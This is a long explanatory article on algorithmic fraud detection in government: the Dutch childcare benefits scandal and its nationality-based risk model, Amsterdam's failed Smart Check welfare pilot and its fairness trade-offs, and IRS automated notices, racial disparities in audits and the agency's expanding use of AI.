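In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what to do about parents who had not paid their contribution. He advised reducing the benefit case by case, though he considered setting it at zero "arguable". The department chose zero and sought confirmation from the courts instead of putting the choice to ministers. The Council of State upheld the rule, and the department then applied it to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

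Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000, and the parents owe the other €2,000 but pay only €1,800.

| Method | Benefit kept | Amount to repay |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €0 | €10,000 |
| In proportion to the costs actually paid (11,800 ÷ 12,000) | €9,833 | €167 |

The cabinet switched to proportionate benefits in December 2019. Until then, the poorest parents generally faced the largest demands, because they received the largest benefits.

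Parents who could not repay could ask for a personal payment plan, with instalments based on their means that usually ended after two years. The department refused such plans to anyone it suspected of malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to clear the whole debt in 24 equal monthly payments, and if they failed, the tax authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

Officials applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A random check in 2020 found it unjustified in 94 percent of cases by the standards of that year. Those cases include some in which officials had only failed to record a reason or to tell the parents what it was, so the parents were not necessarily blameless. A 2016 memo proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000, without verification, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. This would have produced findings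 of bad faith by default, much as MiDAS did in Michigan. The inquiry did not learn what became of the proposal.

### Group investigations of childcare agencies

In 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to catch people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. Many of its targets were childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the Benefits department could stop payments to all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning, and then demand proof from each of them. A single missing document could cost a family several years of benefit.

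Officials called this the 80/20 approach because they assumed that 80 percent of the parents in such a group had done something wrong. This was in effect an estimate of precision, but they had no data to support it. Peter Veld, who headed the tax authority, testified that he had seen the approach as conditional on people being able to get wrong decisions corrected. In practice the department explained its decisions poorly, took far too long over objections and did not review them independently.

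The best-known investigation was CAF 11. After consulting fiscal investigators and prosecutors, officials concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare agency, but the department still pursued the parents.

The department also had a financial reason to keep checking claims. From 2014 it received €25 million a year for extra checks and was expected to recoup that sum each year by reducing incorrect payments. To meet this target, it moved staff in late 2018 from handling parents' objections to checking claims, and a new director then had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

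### The risk classification model

From 2013 the department also checked many more applications before paying them, and used the risk classification model to help choose which ones. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and assessed new ones using several dozen indicators. A staff member then examined each selected application and could ask the parents for more documents. The model itself did not stop payments or order repayments.

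One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Foreign parents living legally in the Netherlands could also be entitled to the benefit, so citizenship did not determine whether an application was correct. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality improper and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. It also criticised the tax authority for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and for using nationality in its search for organised fraud. In December 2021 it imposed a €2.75 million fine.

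### Which part did the harm

| Part of the system | Who or what decided | Direct consequence for parents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | Software selected applications, and staff checked them | Extra scrutiny and delay, with nationality as one of the grounds |
| Group investigations | Officials | Loss of payments before anyone had looked at the individual case |
| All-or-nothing rule | The department, with the courts' approval | Repayment of a whole year's benefit |
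| Malice or gross negligence label | Officials, often without a second assessor | No affordable repayment plan |

Most of the financial damage seems to have come from the rules and the officials who applied them. Without the model, the CAF team would still have investigated agencies it suspected, and the rule adopted in 2009 would still have turned small errors into large debts. If there had been no all-or-nothing rule, a parent whom the model wrongly selected would have sent in documents, waited longer for the money and perhaps repaid a small sum.

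The model was still harmful, because a minor mistake could cost a family a year's benefit. That made an extra check dangerous, and using nationality exposed people to that danger for a discriminatory reason. The 2020 inquiry cannot show how many families got into trouble this way, because risk profiles based on nationality were outside its remit. A more accurate model might have led the department to ruin even more families, because it would have found more missing signatures and underpaid contributions.

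### Parliament and the press asked for toughness first

The coalition that took office in 2010 promised to recover all incorrectly paid benefits, at a time of deep spending cuts and an overstretched childcare budget. Some members of parliament (MPs) saw the danger to parents early. In November 2010 the House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government, in cases of fraud by childminding agencies, to reclaim the money from the fraudsters and spare parents who had acted in good faith. The motion concerned De Appelbloesem, an agency that had let some parents believe they could skip the personal contribution. The social affairs minister, Henk Kamp, replied that parents were responsible for their own applications and could sue the agency, which had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

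In 2012, Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister in charge of the Benefits department, asked for a plan to collect only the unpaid contributions after his officials warned him of the effect on parents. Then the Council of State ruled that the department had correctly set one parent's benefit at zero. Weekers's officials advised full recovery, and he agreed.

Political pressure grew in the spring of 2013, when the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used false addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. The case led to more checks on all benefits, although it did not involve childcare. Weekers told his staff that enough was enough and warned parliament that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, took charge of a new ministerial committee on fraud. Weekers resigned in early 2014 after a long debate in parliament about benefit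 delays caused by a new rule on bank account numbers.

A second, broader inquiry into this period by the House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), found that MPs and journalists had helped make fraud policy harsher. Their interaction favoured one-dimensional stories, and parliament passed poor laws that it then failed to fix. The finding is more credible because members of the House were criticising their own institution. It also complicates the usual picture of a backlash, since public anger helped create the system as well as end it.

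### How the scandal came to light

Parents complained for years with little result. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister from 2012, received letters in 2013 and 2014 describing the repayments demanded in the De Appelbloesem case. Parents who went to court usually lost, and these rulings strengthened the department's belief that the law required the all-or-nothing rule. Litigation therefore protected Dutch officials for years, whereas in Australia it helped to end Robodebt.

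The CAF 11 parents, many of them represented by the lawyer Eva González Pérez, did better. The Council of State condemned the way the department had stopped their benefits. In March 2017 a senior legal specialist inside the department wrote a memo recommending that they be compensated, but managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the whole memo until late 2020. In an August 2017 report on 232 families, the National Ombudsman also called for compensation. A month later the junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later described as idiotic.

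Officials told Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes that autumn, that CAF 11 was an isolated case. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking questions, as did a few MPs, notably Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt, whose party was in the government. In June 2019 the reporters' questions led the department to re-examine its case against the CAF 11 parents, and Snel learned that the department had wrongly treated them as potential fraudsters. The Socialist Party published a collection of similar cases that August.

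In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the interpretation it had upheld for years. The following month, an advisory committee found institutional bias in the CAF 11 case. Snel had allowed debt collection to continue in similar cases, and suspended it in November only because parliament insisted.

### The resignation and the election

The first inquiry reported on 17 December 2020. It concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and that for years "parents never had a chance". The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

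The resignation had limited effect. An election was already due that March, and Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister. His party won 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before, and the same four parties formed another government in January 2022. The Socialist Party, which had done much to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9. Because the election took place during the pandemic, the result is a weak measure of voters' opinion of the scandal, but it gives little support to the idea that wrongful accusations, even on this scale, lose a government votes.

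The 2024 inquiry warned that the underlying patterns persisted and "it could happen again tomorrow". It recommended abolishing the benefits system, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, making the state legally accountable for discrimination, and moving the Council of State's judges into the ordinary judiciary.

Neither inquiry had all the evidence. In August 2026 the cabinet apologised for not telling parliament sooner that officials had rediscovered a "data vault" with tens of millions of documents about the scandal (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'*, 2026). Investigators are examining why the parliamentary committees did not receive the vault's contents. The junior finance minister, Eelco Eerenberg, would consider a criminal complaint against his officials only if it became certain that they had deliberately withheld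 documents (Nieuws.nl, *Eerenberg*, 2026).

### Compensation, and who received it

The cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate victims and expected several thousand. About 70,000 people have come forward, and the government has recognised 44,000 as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, an October 2026 interview with Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible. Palmen was one of the officials who warned early about the treatment of parents. The budget is approaching €12 billion, equal to nearly 480 years of the €25 million that the department's extra checks were supposed to bring in annually. The government has not yet spent the full budget.

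Officials have finished nearly all the full individual assessments, according to a letter to parliament about progress in the first half of 2026 (*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 1848.nl, 2026). The remaining work is mainly objections to those assessments and claims for further damage. The government aims to make a final offer to every parent entitled to further compensation by the end of 2027, but Palmen told parliament in a letter that this target was at risk (*Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 1848.nl, 2026). One foundation that handles such claims settles about 300 a month but would need to settle at least 675 (*Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, Hart van Nederland, 2026).

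MPs from several parties complained in October that Palmen had no concrete plan to speed up redress, as Nieuws.nl's *Kamer eist concrete actie voor sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported. Palmen told them a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. It relied on internal emails and memos, and on seven people closely involved in the assessments (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had recognised these parents as victims and paid each at least €30,000 because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond.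 But the authority had records of such letters, and officials had warned from the start that many of these parents appeared in those records. Earlier in 2026 government auditors concluded that there was no doubt the records were accurate.

NRC's sources said that ministers and senior officials had blocked the use of the records because they feared being accused of mistreating parents again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said nobody could tell how many parents it had wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. It explained that people had at first widely assumed the letter records were incomplete, so the government had decided to believe parents who said they had received nothing. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported that the cabinet does not plan to reclaim the money or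 work out how much it wrongly paid, and that the parents can still apply for further compensation.

The ministry is right that the 20,000 figure is an estimate. A letter also shows only that a parent had a chance to respond, and the department might still have treated the response unfairly. But the auditors' finding undermines the assumption the government relied on. At least one court has found, "with the knowledge of now", that a family who received almost €700,000 had not been victims (Welingelichte Kringen, *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, 2026).

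The government first made parents prove their innocence, then largely stopped checking their claims against its own files. Accepting the claims unchecked was defensible while officials thought the files were unreliable, but it became harder to defend once they had reason to test that assumption and chose not to. According to NRC's sources, the generosity also delayed help for real victims.

### Smart Check: Amsterdam tries a careful design

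Amsterdam's welfare department began designing its own risk model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the national scandal broke. The city hoped the model would avoid the earlier failures.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home, sometimes unannounced. According to figures that city policy adviser Harry Bodaar gave reporters for a story published by the Pulitzer Center, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check, the city's fraud model, would replace the caseworker's first screening but leave the investigation to people. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could spare up to 125 people from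 debt collection.

The model used 15 characteristics of each application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, an algorithm that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

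The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with the city's help, identifies two drawbacks of this in its account of the methods. If caseworkers had been unfair to some group, the model could learn the same unfairness. And more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city also admitted that the label was partly subjective.

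### What "fair" meant

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse calculated four measures of how the first model treated people with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
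| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants was wrong.

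The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the fourth as too concerned with the model's efficiency. If *p* is the share of a group whose applications warrant investigation and *f* the share of the remaining people whom the model flags, the city's measure is:

wrongly flagged share of the group = (1 − *p*)*f*

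The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the others. To make (1 − *p*)*f* equal for both groups, *f* would have to be about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants (0.53 ÷ 0.40). A model that met the city's standard perfectly would therefore be about 30 percent more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong than a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong. The city could have equalised *f* instead, but then a larger share of Dutch applicants would have been investigated needlessly. When groups differ in *p*, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy all such standards at once, so better engineering does not remove the need to choose between them.

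### The correction and the live pilot

The first model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and it was 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also measured bias among its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

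Data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse among applications that did not deserve investigation. In tests, this removed most of the difference between the two groups, but it also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

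Amsterdam argued for going ahead in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms (algoritmes.overheid.nl). It said the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new application, and this time a flag led to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first test. The number of investigations mostly rose, and investigations were barely more likely than before to find a problem.

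The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. That threshold suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases were suspicious. A higher threshold could have fixed this. Lighthouse could not say for certain why the bias had reversed. The city could not reproduce some of its own earlier figures exactly, and because of privacy law, Lighthouse had to rely on the city to run its tests on the real data.

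The city had aimed for fewer and fairer investigations but achieved neither. In late November 2023 it announced it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

### Should Amsterdam have tried?

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the city had been scientific because it tested whether the model worked instead of assuming it did. The record largely supports him. The old method also did harm, because caseworkers were biased too and subjected many people to pointless investigations. The city tested the model against the caseworkers, let outsiders inspect it, published what it used and stopped when the results were bad. The tax authority had done none of this with its childcare model, which was found to be discriminatory only after a data protection investigation.

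Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check from the time it first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In response to its criticism, the city dropped age and several other variables. The members were still unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project.

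The 3 percent figure is not conclusive, because Smart Check looked for significant errors of any kind, and caseworkers were already screening every application. Some objections had nothing to do with the error rate. Henk Kroon, an advocate at a local welfare association, feared that officials would hide "behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, thought that using the model on real people raised fundamental problems that no adjustment could fix. He and Amnesty International think governments should not use AI for such decisions at all. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender.

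Offering people a way to contest decisions may not win them over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI and left their basic opposition unchanged. Some of this opposition is to being scored by a machine when people need help from the state, rather than to wrongful accusation or detection itself, so it would remain even if the system made no errors.

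Building and testing the model on past applications was reasonable, because it exposed the bias of both the software and the caseworkers without putting anyone under investigation. The live pilot is harder to justify. The city could have run the corrected model silently on new applications while caseworkers kept making the decisions, as it had done with the first version. That would probably have revealed the reversed bias, and it would have preserved the comparison with caseworkers, which the city lost when the model replaced them. Instead, the city learned that the model did not work by putting applicants through extra investigations, although their representatives had asked it to stop.

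## Automated notices and audit selection at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, receives more than 165 million individual tax returns a year and audits well under 1 percent of them. Software does most of the other checking. It corrects obvious mistakes and compares returns with records from banks and employers. It also helps choose which returns to audit.

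Members of both parties in Congress have complained about these systems, and some of their complaints resemble those about MiDAS and Robodebt. But the IRS still runs all of the systems. Politicians have mostly asked for better letters, temporary pauses and fairer audit selection, and they have often gotten them.

### Three kinds of check

A "math error" correction is the quickest. When a return contains certain kinds of mistake, section 6213(b) of the tax code lets the IRS change the figures and charge more tax immediately, without an audit. The legal term for this is "summary assessment" (Wilson, 2026, *New Law Brings Transparency to "Math Error" Notices*). The power covers arithmetic mistakes, but also a missing Social Security number for a child, or a claim for a benefit that the taxpayer's age or reported income rules out.

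The IRS typically sends several million math error notices a year, according to *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The service, led by National Taxpayer Advocate Erin Collins, is an independent office within the IRS that helps people in disputes with the agency. A taxpayer who disagrees with a correction has 60 days to ask the IRS to cancel it. The IRS must then cancel it, and can pursue the money only through its ordinary procedure, which lets the taxpayer go to the US Tax Court before paying. A taxpayer who misses the deadline generally has to pay first, claim a refund and then sue for it. So people who never see the letter, or don't understand it, lose by default, much as people did in Michigan, though they lose the disputed tax and not a fraud penalty of several times that amount.

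Matching notices come from a separate programme, the Automated Underreporter, which compares each return with the forms that employers, banks and brokers send to the IRS. If the figures differ, the agency may propose a change, usually in a letter called a CP2000. The taxpayer normally has 30 days to agree or explain. If that does not settle it, the IRS must send a formal notice of deficiency, which gives the taxpayer another 90 days to petition the Tax Court. Unlike Robodebt, which spread a yearly figure over fortnights, the programme compares one yearly figure with another, so the two should agree. They can still differ for innocent reasons, such as when a broker has reported what a customer received for shares but not what the customer paid for them.

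The IRS selects some returns for audit by simple rules or by hand, and others by a model's risk score. It conducts about 70 percent of audits by mail. In an audit, the agency asks the taxpayer for evidence to support an item on the return. If the taxpayer does not reply in time, it generally disallows the item and sends a notice of deficiency.

| | Math error correction | Matching notice | Audit |
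|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A mistake on the return, or a conflict with IRS records | A difference from a bank's or employer's figures | A rule, an examiner's choice or a risk score |
| First step | Extra tax or a smaller refund, at once | A proposed change | A request for evidence |
| Time to object | 60 days | 30 days, then 90 more after a formal notice | A date the IRS sets, then 90 days after a formal notice |
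| Result of silence | The tax becomes final, generally with no access to the Tax Court | A formal notice, then a final tax bill | Disallowance and a formal notice, then a final tax bill |

An audit gives the taxpayer more legal protection than a math error correction does. But the IRS often starts an audit before paying a refund and holds the money until the audit ends. For a low-paid family expecting several thousand dollars, that delay may matter more than the right to go to court.

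### Measuring race without asking about it

The IRS does not collect information on race or use it to select returns. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, nevertheless found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The team, which included university researchers and staff of the IRS and the Treasury, had data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014.

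They inferred each taxpayer's race from first name, surname and census block group, which is a small neighbourhood area. The method starts with the share of people with that surname who are Black. It then adjusts the figure for how common the first name and the neighbourhood are among Black people compared with others. If odds are the probability that someone is Black divided by the probability that they are not, then:

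odds = surname odds × first-name ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Suppose half the people with a given surname are Black, so the odds start at 1. The first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, and a Black person is three times as likely as anyone else to live in that neighbourhood. The odds become 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, a probability of 6 in 7, or about 86 percent.

A probability doesn't establish an individual taxpayer's race, so the researchers estimated the disparity in two ways that tend to err in opposite directions. The first weights each taxpayer's audit record by the probability that the taxpayer is Black. This counts some people partly in the wrong group, which tends to understate the difference. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability and compares the rates on the line at probabilities of zero and one. It tends to overstate the difference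 if people in mostly Black neighbourhoods face more audits whatever their own race. If the errors do run in those directions, the true disparity lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked this on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records.

The resulting gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, while the overall audit rate was only 0.54 percent. Much of it arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. This explains only part of the gap, because Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. They made 21 percent of EITC claims but accounted for 43 percent of EITC audits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong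 Places*. The IRS audited Black claimants more often even when compared with other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

### Why the model's target mattered

To find the cause, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing EITC returns to audit. Ordinary audit records show errors only on the returns that the IRS had picked, so the team used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the agency carries out for research.

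The EITC is a refundable credit, meaning that the government pays it even when it exceeds the tax a person owes. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits. A model could instead look for the largest total of unpaid tax, and it would often choose different people. Here are two invented claimants:

| | Overclaimed credits | Other unpaid tax | Total |
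|---|---|---|---|
| A parent who claims for a child living elsewhere | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| A builder who hides business income | $3,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 |

A model would rank the parent's return first if it sorted by overclaimed credits, but the builder's if it sorted by total unpaid tax.

In the random audits, Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children. The claimants with the most unpaid tax had often hidden business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. In the researchers' simulations, selecting returns for overclaimed credits picked Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while selecting for total unpaid tax picked them at a lower rate.

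The target was only part of the cause, because the actual disparity was larger than the difference in overclaiming would justify. Elzayn and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the IRS's data, such as proxies for child custody, predicted errors less well for some groups than for others. Like the IRS, Amsterdam's welfare department left out the obvious sensitive characteristics and still got biased results.

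The IRS made this choice partly because credits paid in error are public money, and agencies are under pressure from federal law to reduce improper payments. Checking a child's address by mail is also much cheaper than going through a builder's accounts. In the simulations, targeting total unpaid tax found more noncompliance from the same number of EITC audits, but each audit cost more. An agency short of examiners tends to favor cheaper audits, so the disparity was partly due to a limited budget.

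The researchers released their first version in January 2023. That May, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senate Finance Committee chair Ron Wyden that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially cut postal audits of the EITC and some other credits and change how it selected EITC returns, though automated selection continued. The study covers tax years up to 2018, so it cannot show whether the disparity narrowed afterwards.

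Critics of the disparity objected that the agency looked harder for the kind of error made by the parent in the table than for the builder's. A lower error rate would not necessarily fix this, because an audit of the parent would be a correct detection.

### Two retreats in early 2022

The IRS had already faced an outcry over wrongful accusations. At the start of 2022 it had a backlog of millions of paper returns and letters from the pandemic. Its computers kept sending notices that demanded returns and payments from people whose mail was in that backlog. The agency's own delays caused these false positives, and each letter of complaint added to the backlog.

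In January about 200 members of Congress, from both parties, asked the IRS to pause automated collection and ease penalties. Accountants' organisations had been making similar requests. By 9 February the agency had suspended more than a dozen kinds of letter, mostly about missing returns and unpaid balances.

Robodebt's victims waited years for a comparable concession. One likely reason is that the IRS letters reached people of all incomes in every congressional district, many of whom had accountants represented by professional bodies in Washington. Australian ministers could accuse welfare recipients of cheating, but few members of Congress would accuse constituents who had mailed their returns on time.

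The pause was temporary, but it had financial costs for both the government and some taxpayers. The IRS restarted several programmes in February 2024, and revenue from automated collection notices rose by nearly 12 percent that fiscal year, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which summarises a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog. In December 2023 the IRS had waived about $1 billion in late-payment penalties because they had built up while it was sending no reminders.

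The other retreat concerned ID.me, a private company that verifies identities. In late 2021 the IRS announced that people would soon need an ID.me account to see their tax records online, a requirement meant to keep out identity thieves. To open an account, most people would have to photograph an identity document and take a video selfie, which software would compare with the document.

Members of both parties objected to making people give a company their facial data to deal with their own government. Critics also worried that facial recognition makes more errors with darker-skinned people. Then ID.me's chief executive admitted that the company, despite having suggested otherwise, also searched selfies against a larger collection of faces to catch repeat fraudsters. On 7 February 2022 the IRS said it would move away from facial recognition. Two weeks later it offered a live video interview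 as an alternative and kept ID.me for people willing to use it.

ID.me verified the identity of people seeking access to their records, so it is only loosely comparable to a system that looks for unpaid tax. Privacy was a large part of the objection, and perfect accuracy would not have addressed it. But making the selfie optional was enough to end most of the dispute.

### A law about letters

The problems with math error notices predated the backlog and continued after it eased. Many notices gave only a generic reason, such as a miscalculation of income or deductions. Some listed several possible errors without indicating which one applied, and some left out the 60-day deadline.

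The Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act addresses these faults by requiring notices to explain the error clearly, identify the line of the return, give the reason for the change and prominently show the exact date by which the taxpayer must object. The IRS must also test sending notices by certified or registered post. The House passed the bill on a voice vote and the Senate passed it unanimously in October 2025. President Trump signed it on 1 December, to take effect a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act Aims to Modernize IRS Error Notices* (2025).

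The law does not change the underlying system. The IRS can still change a return without an audit, and a taxpayer still has 60 days to contest the change and generally loses access to the Tax Court after missing that deadline. A clearer letter also doesn't make the correction more accurate. But the law does address a problem that was one of the worst features of MiDAS, whose accusations left out the facts people needed to reply.

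The law was also easy to pass, because confusing letters benefit nobody except perhaps the Treasury, and no legislator wanted to defend them. The National Taxpayer Advocate had recommended the change for years. Her annual report goes to the tax committees of Congress without prior review by the IRS or the Treasury (Taxpayer Advocate Service, *Annual Report to Congress*, 2025), an advantage that Australia's Ombudsman lacked. More than half of the provisions in the draft of a much larger bill, the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, also reflected her recommendations. The Senate unanimously passed that bill, which contained 65 reforms, around the end of September 2026 (Cohn, *Senate passes TAS Act*, 2026).

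### Fewer examiners and more software

The IRS was losing the staff who handle replies to its letters while Congress was improving the letters themselves. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the agency about $79 billion, partly for enforcement, but Congress later took back roughly two-thirds of it. The workforce grew to more than 100,000 under President Biden, then fell to around 75,000 after the Trump administration's 2025 cuts. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reported in October that the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people during the year but that its headcount was mostly unchanged.

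TIGTA's figures for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 show what happened to enforcement:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year-end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting known debts | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| Audits of partnerships started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |

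By January 2026 the number of audit and collection staff had fallen again, to 17,517. In fiscal 2025 the IRS started 30 percent fewer audits of individuals than the year before, and 27 percent fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The division that handles small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended, because it did not know what staff it would have.

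The staff cuts do not explain everything in the table. Most of the 76 percent fall in partnership audits came in 2024, when the IRS was still hiring, although NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) links the fall to the departure of auditors. TIGTA also blamed a reorganisation and delays in training.

Over the same period, the agency's use of AI probably grew roughly threefold. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses in June 2025, 77 of them still in development. The IRS had reported 10 in August 2022, but 42 of the 126 had begun before June 2022, and the agency had been slow to list many of them.

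Forty-three of the AI uses concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Most of the compliance tools give a return a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to conduct one. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

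### Can AI replace the missing examiners?

Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, argues that a smaller agency can do as well with better technology. He told the House tax committee in March 2026 that he felt good about the number of employees he had, but conceded that nobody had empirically assessed how many the agency needed, according to Government Executive's *After shedding 25,000 employees* (2026). In an interview with The Spokesman-Review, he called worries about a staff shortage an obsolete way of thinking.

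Some evidence supports him. Matching notices brought in $3.9 billion in fiscal 2025, almost the same as two years earlier. The 2026 filing season went fairly smoothly, and the National Taxpayer Advocate thought the IRS had performed better than expected in most respects, as FedScoop reported. In April Bisignano told senators that enforcement revenue was up 12 percent from a year earlier. However, about $2 billion came from the five largest cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026), and since large audits can take years, earlier staff may have done much of the work on them.

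The Automated Collection System, which pursues unpaid bills, collected $14.1 billion in fiscal 2025 with 2,857 employees, compared with $12.7 billion and 4,828 employees the year before. TIGTA warned against treating the 88 percent rise in collections per employee as a gain in productivity, because the restarted notices had brought in extra money and the staff count came from the end of the year, after many of the people who had helped collect the year's total had left.

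Collecting a known debt is also easier to automate than discovering a hidden one. The IRS projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion in tax voluntarily and on time for 2022, and it attributed 77 percent of this to underreporting. Matching can find unreported wages because employers also report them to the IRS. When a builder takes cash, there may be no second record to match, so someone has to go through the accounts.

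Audit results so far show little sign that AI has filled the gap. The agency had about as many audit and collection staff at the end of fiscal 2025 as at the end of 2023, and considerably more AI, yet its audits brought in 8 percent less. The comparison is rough, because staffing changed a great deal in between and one division had stopped opening new audits, but it suggests that the 2024 peak owed more to staff than to software.

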